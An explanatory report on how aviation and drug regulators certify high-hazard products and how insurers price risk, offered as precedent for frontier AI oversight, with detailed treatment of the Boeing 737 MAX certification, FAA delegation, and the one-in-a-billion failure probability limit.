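# How aviation and drug regulators certify high-hazard technologies, how insurers price their risks, and what has been proposed for frontier AI

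## What certification, drug approval and insurance each decide

Certification, drug approval and insurance are three established ways of dealing with products that can kill people. Aviation authorities examine aircraft designs, and drug regulators examine medicines. Both use approval regulation, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence from required tests. Every approved product still carries some risk, and specialist insurers set the price of covering it.

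Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. People now cite certification, drug approval and insurance as precedents for it because a failure could injure many people who never chose to use the system, and the company that built it knows most about how it behaves. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, described growing support from early 2023 for scrutiny before sale. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

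### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could do harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. US aviation law makes the same distinction. *Safety Management Systems*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines a hazard as a condition or object that "could foreseeably cause or contribute to" an incident or accident, and risk as the "composite of predicted severity and likelihood" of the hazard's effect.

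Most safety work lowers the risk without removing the hazard. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk* gives the example of a barrier that keeps people out of a dangerous area. The area is as dangerous as before, but far fewer people are exposed to it. Similarly, jet fuel is still flammable in a well-designed tank, and a toxic drug is still toxic when a doctor gives a small dose to the right patient.

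The simplest way to combine severity and likelihood into one judgement is to multiply them, but this can give very different risks the same score. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $10 billion both average $10,000 a year, although almost any business could survive the smaller loss and very few could survive the larger. Under the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), staff instead grade severity and likelihood separately, measuring likelihood against hours flown, and place each hazard on a grid. The policy has one grid for commercial aviation and another for general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

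### Control before sale and liability after harm

A state can inspect a product before anyone buys it, or let victims sue after they are hurt. Lawsuits also prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations that decide which method is better: whether officials or the company know more about the activity, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

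A company's ability to pay for harm affects how much financial reason it has to prevent it. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets sells a product that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. The harm averages $100,000 a year, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own loss averages $10,000 a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $50,000 a year on a safety measure that would remove the danger. If victims have only a 50% chance of tracing their injuries to the product and suing, the company's average loss drops to $5,000 a year.

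Liability is cheaper to run than regulation, because a regulator must review every product while courts act only after an injury. The choice between them also depends on who knows more about the risk. A manufacturer that understands its product better than any official can often find cheaper and better precautions than regulations would require, which is an argument for letting the manufacturer choose and holding it to account later. Shavell concluded that legislatures have broadly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and putting direct limits on activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

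Aircraft and drugs fit that description fairly well. One crash can cost more than a small manufacturer is worth, and a patient may never learn that a medicine caused an illness. In practice their makers face both regulation and lawsuits, because neither catches every problem.

Makers can also gain from having rules to meet. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that because courts make errors, some careful firms stay out of useful lines of business for fear of losing cases they ought to win. If officials assess a firm's risk beforehand and set a safety standard to match, a firm that complies can expect a lighter penalty in court, or in some situations no liability. This result is theoretical and applies where society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does. The early history of aviation gives it some support, because the industry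 itself asked for regulation.

### Three different questions

The FAA decides whether an aircraft design meets the applicable safety rules. An aviation authority's finding that it does is called a type certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the head of the agency "shall issue" one on finding that an aircraft "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum standards. The word "shall" makes this mandatory, so an applicant that satisfies the test gets the certificate, and nobody at the FAA has to decide whether the world needs another airliner or whether its usefulness justifies its dangers. Officials settle how much danger is tolerable when they write the standards, long before they review a particular aircraft.

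A type certificate covers only a design. The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explained that a manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which concerns whether the products it builds match the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies designs for the European Union.

Drug regulators cannot work this way, because no medicine is harmless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a drug "safe and effective" for the use described on its label. The agency explains in its guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), that "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) makes the equivalent assessment for the European Union.

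The answer therefore depends on who will take the drug and what else is available to them. FDA reviewers will accept a life-threatening side effect in a medicine for a fatal disease with no other treatment. They tolerate much less in a preventive medicine for healthy people, or where many safer treatments exist. They may also approve a drug for a narrower group than the company wanted, if the benefits outweigh the risks for that group but not for patients at large.

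The FDA judges a drug's benefits and risks for the intended patients as a whole, and it acknowledges that it may therefore reject a drug whose risks some patients would accept. This tends to happen when the benefit is modest or varies a lot from person to person, and when doctors have no good way to predict or prevent the serious harm.

An insurer decides at what price it will cover someone else's loss. Lloyd's of London, the best-known market for unusual risks, is made up of many separate insurers called syndicates. A client normally goes to a broker, who takes the risk to the syndicates. According to Lloyd's, each syndicate's specialist underwriters set the price and handle any claims. Several syndicates often share a single risk. Lloyd's says more than 50 insurance companies and over 200 registered brokers do business there.

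Insurers spread losses further by buying reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to other insurers. When a risk is too large for any one insurer, several may form a pool to cover it jointly. Even these arrangements have limits, which is why nuclear power has its own liability laws.

Unlike a regulator, an underwriter sets a price for a risk or declines it, and the client can take the same risk to another underwriter who sees it differently. Underwriters also consider a narrower set of harms than regulators do. They have to care about losses the policy will pay for, so an injury that never leads to a valid claim costs the insurer nothing, however bad it is for the victim.

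### How the laws came about

According to the FAA's short history, fatal flying accidents were routine in the years after the First World War, when pilots flew at 200 to 500 feet so they could follow roads and railways, and landed at night in fields lit by bonfires. Industry leaders thought the aeroplane had no great commercial future unless the federal government set and maintained safety standards. At their urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and enforcing air traffic rules. The Secretary also had to foster air commerce, so the same office promoted and policed the industry from the beginning.

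Crashes that killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935 kept up the pressure for regulation. A second law, in 1938, created an independent authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. US air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War, and the government had done little about the risk of collisions. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* recounts two more collisions, both between civil and military aircraft, in the spring of 1958. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August.

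The 1958 act founded the agency that became the FAA. The collisions were failures of traffic control, and better control was urgent because jet airliners were about to enter service. The act kept the basic test for aircraft designs. As the Third Circuit noted, Congress copied the provisions on minimum standards and certificates word for word from the 1938 law.

The FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law* records that Congress banned interstate trade in misbranded and adulterated drugs in 1906. The law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's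 laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that the company sent out 633 shipments.

*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the number of deaths at 105, and the FDA's chronology puts it at 107. Many of the dead were children with sore throats. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles and, with the help of local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It was able to seize them on a technicality, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no power to act if the company had called the product a "solution".

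The next year, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, a company could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days, so a drug could reach the market because an overworked reviewer had not acted in time.

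Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, tested that arrangement. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused the US application because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. Ballentine, who worked for the FDA, credited the 1938 law with saving the country from the disaster. That is mostly fair, since the law gave Kelsey the power to refuse, but the company had already sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients had taken it by 1962, and the FDA links it to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

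The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 closed the gap by requiring a company to get the FDA's positive approval and to prove that its drug worked, with evidence from adequate and well-controlled clinical studies. A disaster about safety led to a rule about effectiveness because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drug prices and extravagant advertising, and thalidomide supplied the public anger that his bill had lacked. Similarly, a drug bill had already been before Congress for four years when the elixir killed people in 1937. The deaths also changed both bills. Congress added the section on new drugs to the earlier one, and Kefauver added provisions to his that the FDA had drafted with thalidomide in mind.

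### The maker knows most

The elixir tasted of raspberries, so buyers could not have detected the poison in it. The maker did not know of the poison either, though a few animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have shown the danger. A company may withhold what it knows about a product or, as here, fail to find out. Approval regulation addresses both problems, at least in principle, by requiring the company to produce the evidence and give it to the regulator before it can sell the product.

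The regulator still relies largely on the company for information about the product. Airlines and manufacturers own and control their systems, and the FAA expects them to do their own risk analysis, which it may check with an independent assessment. To reduce this dependence, the U.S. Code requires a company that seeks or holds a type certificate for a large airliner to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, and about any failure the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results. The company must also report new information that would materially alter its earlier submissions. The penalty for knowingly breaking these rules is at most $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the price of one airliner, though the FAA can also refuse or revoke the certificate.

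Insurers have the same problem and fewer powers to deal with it. A client usually knows better than the underwriter how carefully it runs its business, and if the price is based on average risk, the riskiest clients have the most reason to buy. An underwriter can ask questions, insist on an inspection, charge extra for what remains unknown, or decline to insure. Years of past claims make up for much of what clients leave out about a familiar product, but a new technology has no such record, and the client may not know the odds any better than the insurer does.

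## How an aircraft design is certified, and who checks the manufacturer's work

A company that wants to sell a new airliner starts talking to the FAA before it applies for a type certificate. The FAA's manual for its own staff, *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (2023), describes the early steps, which include a briefing on the design and a certification plan explaining how the company intends to show that the aircraft complies with the rules. After the company applies, the FAA assigns a team to the project, along with a board of managers who set the schedule and deal with serious problems.

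### From application to approval

The company and the FAA first have to settle which rules the aircraft must meet, known as its certification basis, because the standards change and a project can last most of a decade. For a new type, these are normally the standards in force on the day the company applied. An airliner application is valid for five years, and a company that takes longer may also have to meet some later rules.

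When an aircraft has a feature that existing standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that feature of that design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft*, developers of new passenger aircraft with electric propulsion, vertical take-off and advanced automation must meet such conditions. If a design doesn't meet the letter of a rule but makes up for it elsewhere, the FAA can record an equivalent level of safety. The FAA and the company work through these questions in documents called issue papers, for which the agency has a standard procedure (FAA, 2010). For novel features, officials therefore have to decide what is safe enough while the company is still designing the aircraft.

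For each rule, the company and the FAA agree on a means of compliance, which is the test, analysis or inspection that will show the aircraft meets the rule. One rule requires a wing to withstand one and a half times the greatest load the designers expect in service for at least three seconds. Another requires the maker of a large airliner to show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half of the exits.

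The manufacturer relies heavily on analysis for complex systems, such as a flight-control computer, because it can't test every combination of failures. Its engineers list the possible failures and work out how each would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. They grade each effect, called a failure condition, on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic, and must show that catastrophic ones are extremely improbable. More severe grades require more analysis and stricter design requirements, so a mistake in grading can weaken all the safety work that follows.

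The company applying for certification does most of the testing. According to the FAA's public guide *How it Works*, the company supplies the engineering data and safety assessments, runs ground and flight tests, and corrects any problems. The agency checks compliance and inspects the prototypes to confirm they match the design. Without that inspection, a good test result might come from a part that differs from the one the company plans to sell.

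Official flight tests begin once the FAA decides that the aircraft probably meets the requirements and issues a type inspection authorisation, which allows FAA pilots to take part. Boeing received this authorisation for the 737 MAX 10, the largest member of its current 737 family, in November 2023, after making more than 400 flights of its own (FlightGlobal, *FAA clears Boeing to start 737 Max 10 certification flights*). By the last planned certification flight in July 2026, the total had reached 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours, with about 1,040 hours of ground testing (Boeing, *737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). The tests included braking on wet runways and stops at maximum energy.

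The type certificate covers the drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and operating limits, and lists the rules the design meets. Separate production and airworthiness certificates come next, and they matter because a factory can build a sound design badly.

Before a foreign airline can fly an aircraft with an American type certificate, the importing country's authority has to validate the certificate by establishing that the design meets that country's own standards. Repeating all the work would take years, so authorities that have agreements with one another accept many of each other's findings and concentrate on new features and on rules that differ. This requires a good deal of trust in the first authority. After the second crash of a 737 MAX in March 2019, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and EASA reviewed the design independently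 before letting it fly again in Europe.

### Time and cost

The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing one takes three to five. Costs are harder to estimate because certification overlaps with development. AOPA's 2003 article *The Road Less Traveled* reported that certifying a small business jet could easily cost $500 million. It also quoted a manufacturers' trade association's estimate that a business jet of medium complexity required 16,000 hours of FAA staff time over five years, or 3,200 hours a year, which is less than two people working full time.

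Repeated certification and production delays to the 777X, Boeing's new long-range airliner, had led to more than $15 billion in accounting charges by late 2025, according to Reuters' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* (2025). Costs this large give a manufacturer a strong reason to keep a project on schedule and avoid anything that might prompt further review.

### Modified designs and older rules

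Many airliners sold as new are modified versions of older ones. The manufacturer applies for an amended type certificate, which approves both the modification and its effect on the original design. The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, determines which standards the modified aircraft must meet.

Under the rule, a changed design must generally meet the standards in force when the company applies to make the change, but there are large exceptions. Older standards can still apply to a change that is not significant, and to any area of the aircraft that the change does not affect. A company can also keep an older standard where the newer one would add little to safety or would be impractical to meet. The FAA considers a change significant if it alters the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions behind the original certification.

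The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a crew-alerting system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. The 737 was then Boeing's only commercial line without such a system, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. The staff thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both MAX crashes.

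Regulators have good reasons to let companies build on old designs. Years of service have already exposed many of their faults, and pilots and mechanics know them well. If every improvement had to meet every modern rule, manufacturers might make fewer improvements. Congress ordered an independent study from Mitre, a non-profit research organisation. Aviation Week's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* reported that Mitre found "no clear safety benefit" in a time limit on amending certificates. Mitre preferred to identify the newer rules that matter most for safety and apply those to derivative designs. The FAA had aimed to update the changed product rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

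### Company engineers who act for the FAA

The FAA does not have the staff to check everything itself. From 2013 to 2017, its certification service issued 1,127 type certificate data sheets, 4,173 supplemental certificates for modifications and 10,340 approvals for parts (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020). It also issued 1,809 airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct safety problems, and monitored the safety of American-designed aircraft worldwide.

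US law therefore allows delegation, in which a manufacturer's own staff make compliance findings on the regulator's behalf. This saves public money and keeps projects from being delayed while they wait for FAA engineers. It also gives the agency access to expertise it would struggle to hire, since the people who best understand a new flight-control computer usually work for the company that designed it.

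Under the older method of delegation, the FAA appoints individuals as designated engineering representatives, who can approve technical data in a particular field much as an FAA engineer would. They may be consultants or employees of the manufacturer. Under the newer method, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a whole organisation, which selects and manages the employees who act for the agency. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. The FAA (2026) describes the company's ODA unit as an independent group that represents the agency, but its members still work for Boeing.

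Delegated staff can end up with most of the certification work. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, the agency had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The number of plans is a poor measure of how much of the risk they cover, and in principle the FAA can delegate the routine plans and keep the difficult ones. To do that, it has to know which plans are difficult, and it depends on the company for much of that information.

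### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and were positioned differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

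The software took that angle from only one of the two sensors on the outside of the fuselage. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight, and push it down again after the pilots had raised it.

A Lion Air crew in Indonesia ran into this fault in October 2018, after a mechanic fitted a faulty refurbished sensor. They survived because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had done this. On October 29 a new crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off,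 killing all 157 aboard.

Boeing's safety analysis depended on pilots recognising an unwanted MCAS activation and stopping it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had graded such an activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of the five grades. If Boeing had graded it as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to have a catastrophic effect.

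Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a condition within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a flight simulator and found the result "catastrophic". One pilot in a simulator is weak evidence about pilots in general, but there is little reason to think that a test pilot would be slower than an ordinary airline crew. The Lion Air pilots also had to deal with a confusing mix of other warnings. Boeing evidently took the simulator result seriously, since it appeared in at least six internal documents on MCAS requirements between 2015 and 2018.

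In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Boeing did not then reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more of its parts failed. Hours after the approval, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

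### What Boeing's delegated staff knew

At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. One of these representatives had agreed in 2013 to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the meeting minutes, calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

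Other representatives noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Delegation had put people with the right knowledge in a position to find the fault, as it should, but colleagues at Boeing discounted the 2016 concerns, and the FAA never heard about them.

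They may have had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a financial incentive to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 MAXs, with options on 191 more, so the total could have come to nearly $400 million. Boeing's managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to simulator training.

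The people in charge at Boeing also lacked important information. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Approval regulation relies on the company knowing its product best, but at Boeing that knowledge was spread among employees who did not always pass it on to their managers.

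The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the regulator's role in the same certification and reported in October 2019. It found that Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted. It also found that the FAA knew too little about the system and was not involved enough to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel heard of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers, which is consistent with the company's own survey.

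A less serious fault shows how the same arrangement worked after approval. Boeing had designed an alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and one of the FAA's representatives at the company agreed to let it postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The regulations did not require the alert, but the approved design included it, so according to the FAA every MAX needed a working one.

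### Whether the process failed

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. Boeing told the House committee that it had found no record of sharing the documents containing the ten-second result with the FAA, and said no rule had required it to. The committee agreed that no rule had required this but argued that one should. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, acknowledged in May 2019 that Boeing and the agency should have designated MCAS a safety-critical system.

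A special committee commissioned by the Transportation Department was much less critical. It found that the FAA had followed its certification process for the MAX and that the process was not fundamentally flawed, although it made 29 recommendations, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. The House staff disagreed, saying that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months were clear evidence that the system itself was broken.

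Airline safety had improved greatly over the previous two decades under much the same system, which supported the special committee's position. But the House staff had the better argument about disclosure. The rules of the time allowed a company to keep a catastrophic simulator result from the regulator, so following them more carefully would not have revealed it.

Ending delegation would not have solved every problem. The House staff also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed safety concerns would go unaddressed.

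### The 2020 reform act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act created the duty to disclose systems that can alter the flight path on their own, which would have covered MCAS. It also bars the FAA from delegating compliance findings until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. For the MAX, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption.

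The FAA also adopted a policy to protect delegated staff. Companies with an ODA must investigate every allegation of interference and report the results to the agency, and their delegated employees may speak to FAA certification officials at any time. This removes a formal obstacle to reporting problems, but employees may still worry that doing so will hurt their chances of promotion, and a policy can only partly relieve that worry.

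The act set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing was going to miss it with two versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, and Congress waived it for both in December 2022. In return, existing MAX aircraft must receive further safety improvements within three years of the MAX 10's certification, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. These include a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, and a third, calculated value for the angle of the nose to check against the two physical sensors.

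### The door plug and Boeing's position in late 2026

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. NTSB investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing because factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and had not put the bolts back. The fault was in production, so even a perfect design review would have missed it.

The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the door-plug failure (The Independent, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*). The fines were tiny for a company Boeing's size, and the production limit probably gave it a much stronger reason to improve. The limit had risen to 47 a month by summer 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume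 self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

The FAA also took back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, on which it had found production problems. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA found comparable production quality in its own weeks and in Boeing's, and it returned the work to the company in full on July 20, 2026. The comparison is useful evidence, although Boeing knew the FAA was watching the results. The agency still inspects the factories, and it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025.

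The FAA has kept more of the work of checking designs for itself. It approved the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after what it called almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). Its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and human factors. They also required changes to the flight-control software and a redesign of the engine anti-ice system, because the old system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

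The MAX 10 followed on October 20, more than nine years after Boeing introduced it at the 2017 Paris air show. It was the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 act, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). Because of its certification, existing MAX aircraft must have the additional safety features by October 2029. Boeing had orders for 1,555 MAX 10s and expected to start deliveries in 2027.

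The 777-9, the first version of Boeing's 777X, entered another phase of FAA flight testing in mid-2026. At the time, Boeing expected approval by the end of the year and first deliveries in 2027, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service*.

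## How the one-in-a-billion failure limit was set and how it is shown

Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" on a scale that determines how rare a fault on a large airliner has to be. The scale comes from section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards, which covers most of an airliner's systems and equipment. The FAA's advisory circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way to comply, but companies may propose others.

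### The five grades

The circular gives a maximum average probability per flight hour for each grade of failure condition.

| Grade | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
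| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

Each grade of failure above minor must be a hundred times rarer than the grade below it. The highest grade starts at two deaths, so a fault that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would destroy a full airliner.

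The regulation states the limit in words instead of figures. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects it to happen to any aircraft of that type during the type's entire service life. The FAA treats the figures as approximate and may accept a calculated rate of up to three times the catastrophic limit.

### Where the figure came from

British officials developed the limit in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. The systems on a new aircraft should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total by analysing every hazard proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred catastrophic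 failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it since.

These were rough inputs, and other accounts reach the same limit from different ones. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in 10 million, which regulators cut to one in 10 million to improve safety. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the limit from the size of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If they have a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions between them, each has to stay near one in a billion for the fleet to have a good chance of avoiding them all.

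Popular airliner types now have thousands of aircraft each. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 450 million hours in total. If the type had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about 45 catastrophes, which would not be "extremely improbable". Real airliners do far better, presumably because most of their failure conditions are well below the limit. The FAA says that the figures are not targets for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That safety record now supports the limit better than the original arithmetic does.

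### Single failures

A single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. A design that relies on one valve alone to prevent a crash breaks this rule, even if the valve fails only once in 100 billion hours, far less often than the limit allows. So in practice, the one-in-a-billion limit applies mostly to combinations of failures.

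The FAA allows narrow exceptions. Engineers can disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it would not happen, but they may not use probabilities to argue this. The agency may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in outside conditions that are extremely remote. Other rules cover certain hazards, such as fragments from a burst engine rotor.

Calculating that a design meets the limit does not prove compliance either. The FAA calls such a result "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", and it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Engineers rarely know the failure rates of components precisely, so they have to justify their data and assumptions. If they cannot check an important assumption, they should allow a wider margin for error or show that the conclusion does not depend on it.

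### Finding failures and combining their probabilities

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, early in the design. They list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They then grade the severity of each failure condition, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and the crew's workload. They also look at combinations, because losing two functions at once can be much worse than losing either. The assessment doesn't require a finished design, so the designers can plan a backup from the start for any function whose loss would be catastrophic.

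For the two most serious grades, engineers usually have to estimate probabilities, often with a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the events that could cause it branching out below. If two independent events must both happen, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If either alone would cause the failure, they add them, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Suppose an aircraft loses a function only if two computers fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses the function about once in 10 billion hours.

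The fault tree calculation is valid only if the two computers fail independently. If one computer failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both machines, such as a water leak, the aircraft loses the function about once in 100 million hours, a hundred times the rate calculated from the fault tree. Engineers therefore look separately for common causes. They check whether equipment installed close together could suffer the same damage, whether a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre could disable several systems, and whether a mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance could affect every copy of a part. If they cannot show that two failures are independent, the rules count them as one failure, which must not be catastrophic.

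Crew error is harder to include in the analysis because the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate its probability. Manufacturers may assume that a crew will respond correctly to a failure if the crew would recognise it and could deal with it without excessive work. Boeing relied on such an assumption in its analysis of MCAS. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists about these assumptions, which may also need testing in a simulator. If a crew might respond too late, the manufacturer has to consider changing the system.

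### An example with a hidden failure

Some failures, called latent failures, show no sign when they happen. If a backup valve sticks, nobody may find out until a mechanic tests it or the main valve fails. The probability that a latent failure is present therefore depends on how often the part fails and the time between inspections.

The circular gives an example with flights that average 2.5 hours. One way to reach a catastrophe combines an active failure, which the crew or the aircraft would detect, with a latent failure that can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours:

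- Active failure: 10⁻⁷ per hour × 2.5 hours = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷
- Latent failure: 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour × 1,000 hours = 4 × 10⁻³
- Both together: 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

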